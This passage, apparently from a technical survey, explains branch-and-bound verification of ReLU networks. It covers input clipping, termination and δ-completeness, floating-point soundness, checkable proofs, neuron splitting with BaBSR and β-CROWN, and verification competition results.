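The formula also shows that clipping shortens the range of input i only if |Aᵢ|wᵢ is greater than |L|. The left side is slope times width, much like ReluVal's influence score. It measures how much the input can change the linear bound, and |L| is how far the bound falls short.

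Clipping removes more if the program cuts the cell first. Suppose that f(x) ≥ 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ and that both inputs lie between 0 and 2, so the cell has area 4. A counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5. Clipping the whole cell raises both lower limits to 0.5 and leaves an area of 2.25, which a later cut divides between two cells. If the program instead cuts the cell at x₁ = 1 and then clips each half, the remaining areas are 0.25 and 1.5, a total of 1.75.

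| Order | Left cell | Right cell | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then cut at x₁ = 1.25 | 0.75 by 1.5 | 0.75 by 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cut at x₁ = 1, then clip | 0.5 by 0.5 | 1 by 1.5 | 1.75 |

In the second row, x₁ is at most 1 in the left half, so x₂ must be at least 1.5 there. This bound on x₂ does not follow in the uncut cell, where x₁ could be as high as 2.

With these steps added, one round of the search works as follows.

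1. Take a batch of waiting cells, along with the linear functions stored when the program bounded their parents.
2. Choose the hidden neurons whose limits are most worth improving.
3. Bound every cell, using the stored functions to tighten the limits of the chosen neurons.
4. Cut each cell that is still unsettled and give both halves its new linear function.
5. Clip each half.
6. Discard the halves that are empty or already proved, and return the rest to the list.

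A half has nothing left to search if clipping moves a lower limit above the corresponding upper limit. The linear function is then positive throughout that half, so the program can prune it without another pass through the network.

Some properties provide several linear functions for clipping. An ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" if, at every input, at least one of the other four scores is lower. A counterexample would have to fail all four comparisons, so the program can clip with all four functions. If several requirements must all hold, a counterexample may break only one of them, so the program has to treat each requirement separately.

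Zhou and colleagues call shrinking the box "relaxed clipping". Step 3 is "complete clipping", the more precise version that keeps the slanted boundary. It processes several linear functions one at a time, so their order can affect the result. On a hard ACAS Xu property, taking the functions closest to the cell's centre first made little difference. This order further improved only about 4 per cent of the tightened limits, and half of those by no more than 0.03 per cent.

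### What clipping saves and what it costs

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three competition benchmarks where the search cuts inputs. In one, the verifier must prove properties of Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles at its resting state. The others are ACAS Xu and nn4sys, a collection of networks for computer systems such as databases. The table lists the number of subproblems in millions and the total time in seconds.

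| Method | Lyapunov: subproblems | Time | ACAS Xu: subproblems | Time | nn4sys: subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 | 115 | 7.15 | 281 | 4.44 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 | 99 | 3.12 | 151 | 2.69 | 1,194 |
| Relaxed, after the cut | 66.4 | 98 | 2.56 | 150 | 2.30 | 1,166 |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 | 84 | 1.53 | 169 | 2.14 | 2,846 |

Every version proved all 40 Lyapunov properties and all 194 nn4sys properties that the search without clipping proved. On ACAS Xu, clipping raised the number of properties proved from 138 to 139.

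Complete clipping always gave the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest method only on the Lyapunov benchmark. There it reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the time by only 27 per cent, because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems, but each took almost four times as long, so the total time rose by 80 per cent. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks.

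The ACAS Xu totals depend heavily on two properties. Without clipping, property 73 accounted for about three quarters of all subproblems. Relaxed clipping after the cut reduced its count from 5.5 million to 230,000 and its time from 19.2 to 2.6 seconds. Property 65 was the one the search could not prove without clipping, and complete clipping proved it in 6.9 seconds. Relaxed clipping roughly halved the subproblems for the remaining properties, but each still took about one second, and complete clipping made them slightly slower. The total of 281 seconds also seems to include the 120 seconds that the search spent on property 65 before stopping without a proof, so most of the apparent time saving on this benchmark comes from that property.

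Clipping matters more on problems that would otherwise take days. Zhou and colleagues tried to verify the stability of a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, moving in a vertical plane. Without clipping, the search did not finish within its three-day limit. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion. For a larger range of starting states, the search finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

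A program can also apply complete clipping to only some neurons. In a separate test on the Lyapunov benchmark, the time fell steadily from 13.4 seconds with no neurons selected to 7.7 seconds with all of them. On an image classifier, for which the search splits neurons instead of inputs, selecting 20 neurons per layer proved two more properties than selecting none, in about the same average time. Selecting all of them almost doubled the time, and the search timed out on one of the two extra properties.

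Memory also limits complete clipping. The memory needed grows with the product of the number of cells in the batch, the number of neurons in the widest layer, and the number of linear functions. For a wide network, the program may therefore have to use smaller batches or select fewer neurons.

Relaxed clipping needs little memory, but it is less effective with many inputs. Under the rule for the new width, if 784 pixels have equal influence on the linear bound, clipping removes part of the cell only when the bound falls short by less than one pixel's influence, which is 1/784 of the bound's range over the cell.

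## When the search finishes and what completeness requires

Better cuts and tighter bounds make the search faster, but they don't guarantee that it ends. A matching program can stop once a cell's diameter falls below a chosen limit, as Breuel's does. It may then return two or more placements without determining which is best, because the ranges it has computed for their quality still overlap. That is acceptable if any of them would do. A verifier has to settle every cell, however small, because any undecided cell leaves the robustness question unanswered.

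### How many cuts are enough

A short argument explains the limit that Wang and colleagues prove for the excess width of plain intervals. The computed output range of a cell is never wider than L times the cell. If the region has width w and the program divides every input's range into N equal parts, each cell has width w/N and a computed range at most Lw/N wide. That range contains at least one value that the network really takes, so neither end can lie more than Lw/N outside the true output range. Counting both ends, the excess width is at most

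2Lw/N.

Only the lower end matters for a margin, so the error there is at most Lw/N. In the toy network, y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂), L is 2 and w is 4, so the error is at most 8/N. The smallest margin is 1, so nine parts per input, or 81 cells, are certain to be enough. The search in the earlier run had to prune only four cells. The theorem gives a larger number because it assumes the worst case in every cell.

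Splitting each of d input ranges into N equal parts makes N^d cells. Taken literally, the paper's formula combines only the N diagonal cells, each made from the same-numbered part of every range, so it leaves out most of the region. For example, if the output is x₁ − x₂ and both inputs range from 0 to 1, splitting each range in half gives two diagonal cells. Their combined output range is −½ to ½, but the true range is −1 to 1. The theorem holds if the formula covers all N^d cells, but that number becomes unmanageable with many inputs.

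The cuts must also make the cells small in every direction that affects the output. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, assume that each cut reduces a cell's diameter by at least a fixed factor. Cutting away from the cell's boundary is not quite enough to guarantee this, although they say it is. A program that always halved the same side of a square would never get the diameter below the length of the other side. Halving the longest edge does satisfy the assumption. With five inputs, each such cut reduces the diameter by at least 7 per cent.

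### When the smallest margin is zero

If the smallest margin in the region is positive, the search ends once every bound's error is smaller than that margin. When the error is proportional to the cell's width, a smallest margin of 0.001 may require cells a thousand times narrower than a smallest margin of 1 would.

If the smallest margin is negative, say −0.5, the search finds a counterexample once the cells are small enough. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K, it stays negative at every point less than 0.5/K from the minimum. A cell that contains the minimum and has a diameter below 0.5/K therefore consists entirely of counterexamples, so testing any point in it is enough.

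If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may never end. For example, two ReLUs can compute f(x) = |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 2, the only counterexample is x = 0, since a tie counts as a failure. The program tests the midpoint of each cell and cuts there.

| Surviving cell | Midpoint | f at the midpoint | Half that it can prune |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
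| −1 to 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1 to −0.25 |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 to 0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 | −0.25 to −0.0625 |

The point 0 lies one third of the way along the starting cell. Repeated halving only places midpoints at fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so no midpoint lands on 0. The cell containing 0 has a true minimum of 0, so no valid lower bound for it can be positive. One cell therefore remains after every split, even if the bounds are exact.

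*Fast and Complete* counts a tie as safe, so a lower bound of exactly 0 would be enough to settle this example at once. That rule would not help when the bounds approach 0 from below. For example, the difference between two identical units, max(0, x) − max(0, x), is always 0, but linear relaxation gives it a slightly negative lower bound on every cell with 0 in its interior.

A point where the margin touches zero without going negative can also prevent a search from finding a counterexample elsewhere. Let f(x) be the smaller of |x| and 1.5 − x, again between −1 and 2, so that every x above 1.5 has a negative margin. A depth-first search that always takes the left half first will keep halving towards 0 and never open the cell from 0.5 to 2, where its second test point would be a counterexample. A search that always opens the cell with the smallest lower bound avoids this problem, because the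 bounds near 0 approach zero while the bound on the cell with the negative margins stays below zero.

For a trained network and a fixed region, a smallest margin of exactly zero would be a coincidence. But users often want the largest perturbation radius that a verifier can certify. As the radius grows, the smallest margin in the box falls continuously, reaching zero where the box stops being safe. At radii close to that limit, the smallest margin is therefore close to zero, and the search needs very small cells.

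Some benchmarks deliberately include networks whose smallest margin is exactly zero. Half of the 3-SAT networks that Ladner and colleagues describe encode a satisfiable formula. A counterexample must make a particular output zero or less, and that output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The smallest margin for the satisfiable formulas is therefore exactly zero, and it occurs at a corner of the input box. A search that tested only midpoints would never find this corner, because midpoints lie inside their cells.

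### Accepting a tolerance

Anderson and colleagues deal with the zero case by changing one line of their verifier, Charon. Charon follows the usual verification loop, except that it looks for a counterexample in each cell with projected gradient descent before it tries to prove the cell safe. The original version stops when it finds a point with f(x) ≤ 0. The changed version stops when

f(x) ≤ δ,

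where δ is a small positive number that the user chooses. With δ = 0.1, the search on |x| stops at the fourth midpoint.

This version always finishes. Once a cell is small enough, its lower bound is less than δ below the margin at any point in it. If the test point has a margin of δ or less, the program stops. If its margin is greater than δ, the lower bound is positive, so the program prunes the cell.

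Charon's guarantee is called **δ-completeness**. A "safe" answer still means every input in the region has a positive margin. Otherwise, Charon returns a point whose margin is at most δ, which may not be a counterexample. If the smallest margin is δ/2, for example, the region is safe but Charon may report it as unsafe. Because δ is a difference in scores rather than a distance between inputs, the returned point may also be far from any real counterexample.

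The general loop of Bunel and colleagues, which computes the smallest margin, also has a tolerance: it stops when the lowest margin found and the lowest remaining bound differ by less than a chosen amount. The true minimum lies between the two, so if the margin found is positive and the bound is not, the search has not determined whether the network is robust.

The organisers of the verification competition also used to accept counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, Ladner and colleagues have required a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that reported it still gets full points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise verifiers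 that answered "safe".

### Solving the last cells exactly

A program can avoid a tolerance by solving the surviving cells exactly. This is easy if every neuron is stable in the cell, because the margin is then affine. But in the |x| example, the surviving cell always contains the point where both neurons switch, so no number of midpoint cuts makes them stable. The program has to treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases. The margin is x in the first case and −x in the second. In both, a linear programming solver finds the minimum at x = 0, which is the counterexample.

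A mixed-integer program leaves this choice of cases to the solver. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that gives each unstable neuron an extra variable s, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output p must satisfy

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ z,  p ≤ u·s,  p ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces p to be 0, and setting s = 1 forces p to equal z, so the encoding is exact. The solver may have to try exponentially many combinations, so verifiers use it selectively. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks, and a newer verifier, Bright, can pass individual subproblems to such a solver.

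A search that splits every neuron into its two states can still be incomplete if the bounding method ignores the conditions that the splits impose. *Fast and Complete* pointed this out, noting that earlier work had usually taken completeness for granted. Suppose that p and q are both max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, and that the margin is p − q + 0.4. When p is active and q is inactive, the margin becomes x + 0.4. A backward pass over the whole range of x gives a lower bound of −0.6, and no neurons are left to split. But p can be active only if x ≥ 0, and q can be inactive only if x ≤ 0. A linear program includes both conditions, which leave only x = 0, and gives the correct bound of 0.4.

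### Searching a finite grid

Restricting the search to digital images would also guarantee that it finishes. Each pixel usually has one of 256 brightness values, which a program scales to k/255 for a whole number k. With a perturbation radius of 2/255, a pixel can take at most five values. The search could stop dividing a cell when it contains a single image and run the network on that image.

The search would then always finish in principle, but a digit with 784 pixels could have up to 5⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. The result would also be weaker, because it would not cover inputs between the grid points. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that some data, such as the HIGGS collection of particle-physics measurements, do not lie on any grid.

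### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

The arguments so far assume exact arithmetic. Murray explains that rounding in either the verifier's calculations or the running network can invalidate a certificate.

Breuel's matcher and ReluVal both use outward rounding to account for rounding error in the verifier's own calculations. Wang and colleagues found 32-bit numbers precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks. But outward rounding limits how much cutting can help, because every computed range keeps some width, however small the cell. The program therefore cannot determine the sign of a margin that is closer to zero than the accumulated rounding error. Breuel's program can return several placements that it cannot rank, which he attributes to limited precision rather than the search and says is very rare in practice.

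A bound that is correct for a network in exact arithmetic may be wrong for the network a computer runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the deployed network's output depends on details such as numerical precision and the order of additions. They built networks that exploit these details and misled every verifier they tested.

Murray looked for the same problem in ordinary image classifiers and found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no image that disproved a certificate. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most images have a margin larger than the errors. Murray also showed that someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger without changing what a certifier based on exact arithmetic computes.

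A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be extremely close and still produce outputs that differ by a whole rounding step. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and separately computes a limit E on how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region. A cell search could likewise prune a cell only if the lower bound on the exact margin is greater than E. On most of the models Murray tested, the stricter check lost few certificates. Murray proved the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

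Tools made for verifying ordinary software can also check the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of these tools on 912 problems. With the CORE-MATH library as a model of the mathematical functions, ESBMC gave 131 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones, but left 781 problems undecided. CBMC gave 375 correct verdicts and 69 incorrect ones.

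Among the specialised verifiers, PyRAT accounts for floating-point rounding and is complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In their 2026 description, the developers limit the floating-point claim to runs on CPUs, not GPUs.

Even a counterexample can depend on the machine if its margin is close enough to zero. The organisers now check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but still dependent on that software.

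### Catching wrong verdicts

Verifiers in the competition earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so they usually notice a wrong "safe" only when another verifier finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues recall a 2023 benchmark for which no verifier found a counterexample. Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the benchmark, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

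This kind of cross-checking may catch little, as SobolBox illustrates. SobolBox samples inputs, estimates the output range and returns "safe" if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. It returned 204 of them in the main track of the 2026 competition, but the organisers counted only two incorrect SobolBox results of any kind.

SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues' collection of networks with planted counterexamples, does not depend on a rival verifier. Half of the original boxes have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't pass by assuming that every box is unsafe. Besides the pooling error described earlier, the benchmark exposed wrong verdicts from Marabou. The cause is still unknown, but Marabou's developers suspect the connection to a commercial solver. The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type. Passing them does not prove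 that a verifier is free of other bugs, for the same reason testing does not prove a network safe.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can instead supply evidence for each verdict. A counterexample is enough to support "unsafe". For "safe", *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof tree that copies the search tree. Each leaf stores multipliers that combine the linear constraints of its subproblem into an obvious contradiction. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

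The toy network has a very short proof of this kind. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the output is −(x₁ + x₂), so a counterexample to y > −5 would need

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5,  x₁ ≤ 2,  x₂ ≤ 2.

Adding the last two inequalities gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which contradicts the first. The other case is symmetric, so the whole proof consists of one split and three multipliers for each case, all equal to 1. To check it, a program only has to confirm that the two cases cover the region and repeat the additions.

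*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct is usually infeasible because verifiers are complex and optimised for speed. Proving a small checker correct is more realistic, but the checker built into Marabou is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids this by writing all the multipliers as fractions and checking them exactly.

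*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports on the first checker for network verification that has itself been formally proved correct. According to *PICID* (2025), that checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. *PICID* writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so that existing checkers can read them.

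Proof size is a harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Marabou's proofs grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The fastest quadrotor verification in the previous section examined 1.1 billion subproblems, so its proof tree would have hundreds of millions of leaves.

A search over boxes could store less at each leaf. It would need to list the pruned cells and the slopes used to bound them. The checker would then recompute each bound and confirm that the cells leave no gaps. *TorchLean* (2026) provides some of the necessary parts in the proof assistant Lean, including interval arithmetic and CROWN-style bounds. Its checker recomputes each step and rejects a certificate whose bounds do not match.

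Such an exact proof is still about the exact network, so applying it to the deployed network requires a limit such as Murray's E. The competition does not yet require proofs for "safe" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

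## Why many inputs defeat the search, and splitting neurons instead

A search that is certain to finish may still need more cells than any computer could examine. The number of cells depends most on how many inputs the network has, but also on the margin and the quality of the bound.

### Counting the cells

Suppose the margin is 0.5 throughout a region of radius 1, and the program bounds it with a Lipschitz constant of 10, measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate. A cell of half-width r then has the lower bound 0.5 − 10r, which is positive only if r is below 0.05. The region is 2 wide and each cell must be narrower than 0.1, so the program needs about 20 cells along each coordinate, or about 20^d cells for d inputs.

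| Inputs | Cells after one cut per input | Cells with 20 parts per input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 10³⁹ |
| 784 | 10²³⁶ | 10¹⁰²⁰ |

Faster computers hardly change this. The quadrotor search with relaxed clipping examined 2.6 billion subproblems in 58 hours, about enough to cut each of 30 inputs once on every branch, while an MNIST digit has 784 inputs.

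### What adaptive cutting saves

Branch and bound puts most of its cells where the margin is small, because cells can be larger elsewhere. With the same Lipschitz constant, a cell can have a half-width of almost 0.5 where the margin at its centre is 5, but only 0.05 where the margin is 0.5. One of the large cells replaces 100 small ones if there are two inputs and 100,000 if there are five. If the margin is small everywhere, the search saves nothing over a uniform grid.

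The margin f(x) = 0.5 + 10 · max |xⱼ| is 0.5 at the centre of the region and rises by 10 per unit of distance in every direction. A program that always halves the longest edge can prune every cell once it has cut each input's range in half. The cells then have a half-width of 0.5 and a margin of 5.5 at the centre, so their lower bound is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. This takes 4 cells instead of 400 with two inputs, and 32 instead of 3.2 million with five, but it still takes 10²³⁶ with 784. The program cannot prune any cell earlier, because while any input is uncut, it has to subtract 10 from a centre margin of at most 5.5.

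A tighter bound may need no cuts, in which case the number of inputs matters little. Having many inputs becomes a problem when the bound narrowly fails. In the steering network, the excess width of the interval bound was the sum of one contribution from each input. If 784 pixels contribute equally, halving the range of one pixel removes 1/1,568 of the excess width and doubles the number of cells. To halve the excess width, the program must cut all 784 pixels on every branch.

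### ReluVal on aircraft and on digits

ReluVal, which splits input ranges, did very well on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, but the speedup varied widely. Both programs took roughly 33 hours on one property, while on another ReluVal took 0.1 seconds and Reluplex took 43 minutes. ReluVal also found counterexamples in all 40 problems known to have them, while a strong attack started from 50 random points found them in only 24.

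In the same experiments, the running time depended strongly on the depth of the search, because each extra level can double the number of cells. Cutting the most influential input, instead of taking the inputs in turn, reduced the average depth by only 11 per cent but the running time by 96 per cent. If every branch were 45 cuts deep, removing five levels, or about 11 per cent, would leave one cell in 32.

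Wang and colleagues then tried ReluVal on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. They let every pixel change by up to a fixed number of grey levels, called the radius. Of 1,000 test images, ReluVal proved 956 safe at a radius of 1 and 721 at a radius of 2. At larger radii, the share proved safe fell quickly towards zero and more runs timed out.

The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 39.4 per cent of 5,000 images at radii up to 5. This seems to combine the results for 1,000 images at each of five radii. If so, only 293 of the 1,970 proofs were at radii 3, 4 and 5, covering fewer than one in ten of the images tested at those radii.

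In their later paper on Neurify, Wang and colleagues wrote that cutting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Neurify therefore splits neurons instead. They reported that it was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier programs. Part of this gain comes from Neurify's tighter linear relaxation, so the figures do not isolate the effect of splitting neurons.

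### Splitting a neuron

Let z be the input of an unstable neuron and p = max(0, z) its output. Neuron splitting replaces the current problem with two:

- in the active case, the program adds the condition z ≥ 0 and sets p = z;
- in the inactive case, it adds the condition z ≤ 0 and sets p = 0.

Every input of the network belongs to at least one case, so the split loses no counterexample. In each case the neuron is exactly linear, so the triangle that enclosed its graph shrinks to a line, and the error from the triangle disappears.

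For the toy network y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂), one split is enough to prove that y > −5.

| Case | First unit | Second unit | Lower bound on y | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | −x₁ − x₂ | −4 | 1 |

Neuron splitting cuts the square along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The condition on the first unit also determines the state of the second, because their inputs are opposite. The search with plain intervals and input cuts had to divide the square into four quarters, and both units were still unstable in two of them because the line runs diagonally through those quarters.

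Splitting neurons instead of inputs matters much more when there are many inputs. Suppose a neuron switches where 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, add up to zero. If the program cuts every input at zero, it gets about 10²³⁶ boxes, and the neuron is stable in only two of them: the one where all the inputs are positive and the one where all are negative. Splitting on the neuron itself gives two pieces, and the neuron is stable in both. But these pieces are no longer boxes, so bounding them takes more work.

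### Why finitely many splits suffice

No branch needs to split the same neuron twice, so in a network with n ReLUs a branch ends after at most n splits, and there are at most 2^n final cases. In each final case, every neuron's state is fixed, so the margin is an affine function of the inputs and all the conditions are linear. Solving a linear program then gives the exact minimum or shows that no input satisfies the conditions.

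In exact arithmetic, neuron splitting therefore finishes even when the smallest margin is zero, and needs no tolerance. Bunel and colleagues point out that input cuts have one advantage in return, because a narrower input range tightens the limits of neurons in every layer, whereas a neuron split may do little for the layers before it.

### Which neuron to split

The order of the splits determines whether the search ends early or approaches 2^n cases. Neurify first splits the unstable neurons with the largest gradient, meaning those whose input can change the output most. It then passes both cases to a linear programming solver. If the solver finds a possible counterexample, Neurify runs the network on it, because the relaxation may have produced a false one. If the counterexample is false, Neurify splits another neuron.

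Bunel and colleagues proposed BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound. It uses the backward pass that rewrites the margin in terms of earlier and earlier neurons. When the pass reaches a neuron, the margin contains that neuron's output with some weight a. The neuron's input lies between l and u and includes a constant b. In the notation used here, with

s = u/(u − l) and g = −ul/(u − l),

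the neuron's score is

| min(−s·a·b, (1 − s)·a·b) + g · max(0, −a) |.

Here s is the slope of the relaxation's upper line and g is the largest gap between that line and the ReLU. The first term estimates how the split changes the contribution of b. The relaxation multiplies b by s, while the active case multiplies it by 1 and the inactive case by 0, and the formula takes the worse of the two changes. The second term is the amount the relaxation subtracts from the lower bound because of this neuron. It is zero for a neuron with positive weight, because the pass then uses a lower line through the origin.

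The margin f = x + p − q + 0.4 from the section on choosing cuts illustrates the score. In it, p and q both equal max(0, y), x is between 0 and 4, and y is between −1 and 1. The constants for p and q are zero, and g is ½ for each.

| Neuron | Weight a | Score |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 |
| q | −1 | ½ |

BaBSR splits q. If q is active, the relaxation of p can use the line p ≥ y, which gives f ≥ x + 0.4. If q is inactive, it can use p ≥ 0, which gives the same bound. Both cases therefore have the lower bound 0.4.

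An exact estimate would need two extra backward passes for each candidate neuron. BaBSR ignores how a split affects earlier layers, so it can score all the neurons in one pass. Bunel and colleagues found that this works when the weights in each layer are of similar size. They added an exception for convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. Splits in the layer with the most zero weights often achieved little, so BaBSR splits neurons in that layer only when the scores elsewhere are small.

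### Putting the split into the bound

An ordinary backward pass ignores the conditions that the splits impose. A linear programming solver includes them but is slower. β-CROWN (2021) adds these conditions to the backward pass.

The idea is to subtract something that cannot be negative. If a case requires z ≥ 0, then for every number β ≥ 0

f(x) ≥ f(x) − βz(x)

at every input in that case. Any lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore also a lower bound on f within the case. If the case requires z ≤ 0, the program adds βz instead. Each split neuron has its own β.

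In the earlier example of p − q + 0.4, where both units are max(0, x), the backward pass gave only −0.6 for the case with p active and q inactive. The margin in that case is x + 0.4. Since p is active only if x ≥ 0, the program may now subtract βx:

x + 0.4 − βx.

With β = 1, this is 0.4 for every x, which is the bound that a linear program would give.

In the backward pass, the extra term only changes the coefficient of z, so it adds almost no work. The program raises the bound by adjusting the βs and the slopes of the relaxation in gradient steps. It can stop at any time, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. Once all neurons are split, the best βs give the same result as the linear program. If no input satisfies the conditions, the bound can rise without limit, and the program prunes the case.

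According to the report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the combination so it can skip other cases that contain it.

### Tests on digit classifiers

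Bunel and colleagues compared the two kinds of splitting on convolutional digit classifiers, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a smaller version with 1,226. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, they used perturbation radii from 0.11 to 0.175, or about 28 to 45 grey levels. These radii are far larger than those in the ReluVal test, but these networks were trained to be robust.

They first tested on the properties of the smaller network that a mixed-integer program could settle within 100 seconds. BaBSB, their best method on ACAS Xu, cuts inputs. It settled some of these properties but did much worse than the mixed-integer program. Trying out its cuts takes a long time with 784 inputs, and the inputs are only a small share of the places where the problem could be split.

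Neuron splitting by itself was no better. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and Bunel and colleagues' reluBaB all split neurons, and none settled a single property within 100 seconds. Planet has no rule for choosing a good neuron to split, and reluBaB always takes the first unstable one. After every split, reluBaB also solves linear programs for the limits of all the hidden neurons, which is far too slow in a network of this size.

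With an hour per property, BaBSR was the best method overall on the full sets of 1,200 properties for the smaller network and 1,000 for the larger one. On the hardest properties of the smaller network, the mixed-integer program did slightly better. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's rough scores become unreliable after many splits. Each linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, so BaBSR could solve about 21,000 in an hour. On the larger network each took more than 2 seconds, so BaBSR ran out of time after far fewer splits.

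### Separating the effects of inputs, width and margin

A digit classifier differs from an ACAS Xu network in many ways at once. To study these differences separately, Bunel and colleagues built a set of 27 networks called PCAMNIST. The basic network has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 neurons and a true property with a margin of 1,000. Each of the others changes one of these numbers. For example, the number of inputs ranges from 5 to 784, and the layer width from 10 to 100 neurons.

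More inputs and wider layers made the problems harder for almost every method. Properties with a large margin were easy whether they were true or false, and those with a margin near zero were much harder. Problems that were hard for one method were mostly hard for the others, so the difficulty seems to come from the problems themselves. With only 27 networks, these are trends rather than precise measurements.

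A second set, TwinStream, shows that input cuts can work poorly even when networks have few inputs. It contains 81 small networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs, and all the properties are true. The neurons within each layer have highly correlated weights, so they tend to switch together. The two methods that cut inputs, BaB and BaBSB, did worst, and the mixed-integer program did best.

The identical units p and q suggest why. The relaxation treats them as independent in every cell where they are unstable, so input cuts have to follow the surface where the units switch. Splitting p also determines the state of q. BaBSR misses this benefit because it scores one neuron at a time and assumes the others stay unchanged. Its scores were of little use on these networks, and it also did poorly.

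A variant called BaBSRL recomputes the limits of one layer with a linear programming solver after each split. It did better than BaBSR, which uses only rough limits, and reluBaB, which recomputes the limits of every layer. The counterexamples that Reluplex reported for several properties were all false.

### The limit of neuron splitting

In the worst case, neuron splitting needs even more cases than cutting each input once. ACAS Xu has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive states. For the digit classifier with seven layers of 250 units, the number is about 10⁵²⁷, compared with 10²³⁶ for one cut per pixel.

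The method can work anyway because most neurons never need a split. Wang and colleagues note in the Neurify paper that, in most networks, only a small proportion of the ReLUs are unstable over a given region. With 30 unstable neurons there are at most about a billion cases, however many inputs the network has. The program can settle many of these before it has split every neuron, because they are impossible or their bound is already high enough. A larger perturbation radius makes more neurons unstable, and each one can double the number of cases.

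Because of this, the difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, makes stable neurons in a network unstable without changing any output. The region, the property and the true margin stay the same, but the new network is harder to verify. The 2026 competition included 120 problems that Li and Nguyen had selected or produced in this way. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, and PyRAT settled 94.

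### What current verifiers do

Most leading verifiers now use both kinds of splitting. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time and repeatedly shrinks the region that could contain counterexamples. α,β-CROWN splits inputs on problems such as ACAS Xu and neurons on image classifiers.

Ladner and colleagues presented the results of the latest competition in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, and the best verifier on each received 100 points. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, with 2,344 of 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,279. PyRAT was third with 1,814 and CORA sixth with 1,056.

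Two simpler entries help show what splitting adds. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes CROWN bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits anything. Agate combines an attack with plain interval bounds and input cuts, much like the basic verification loop. The table shows how many properties each program proved on six of the benchmarks.

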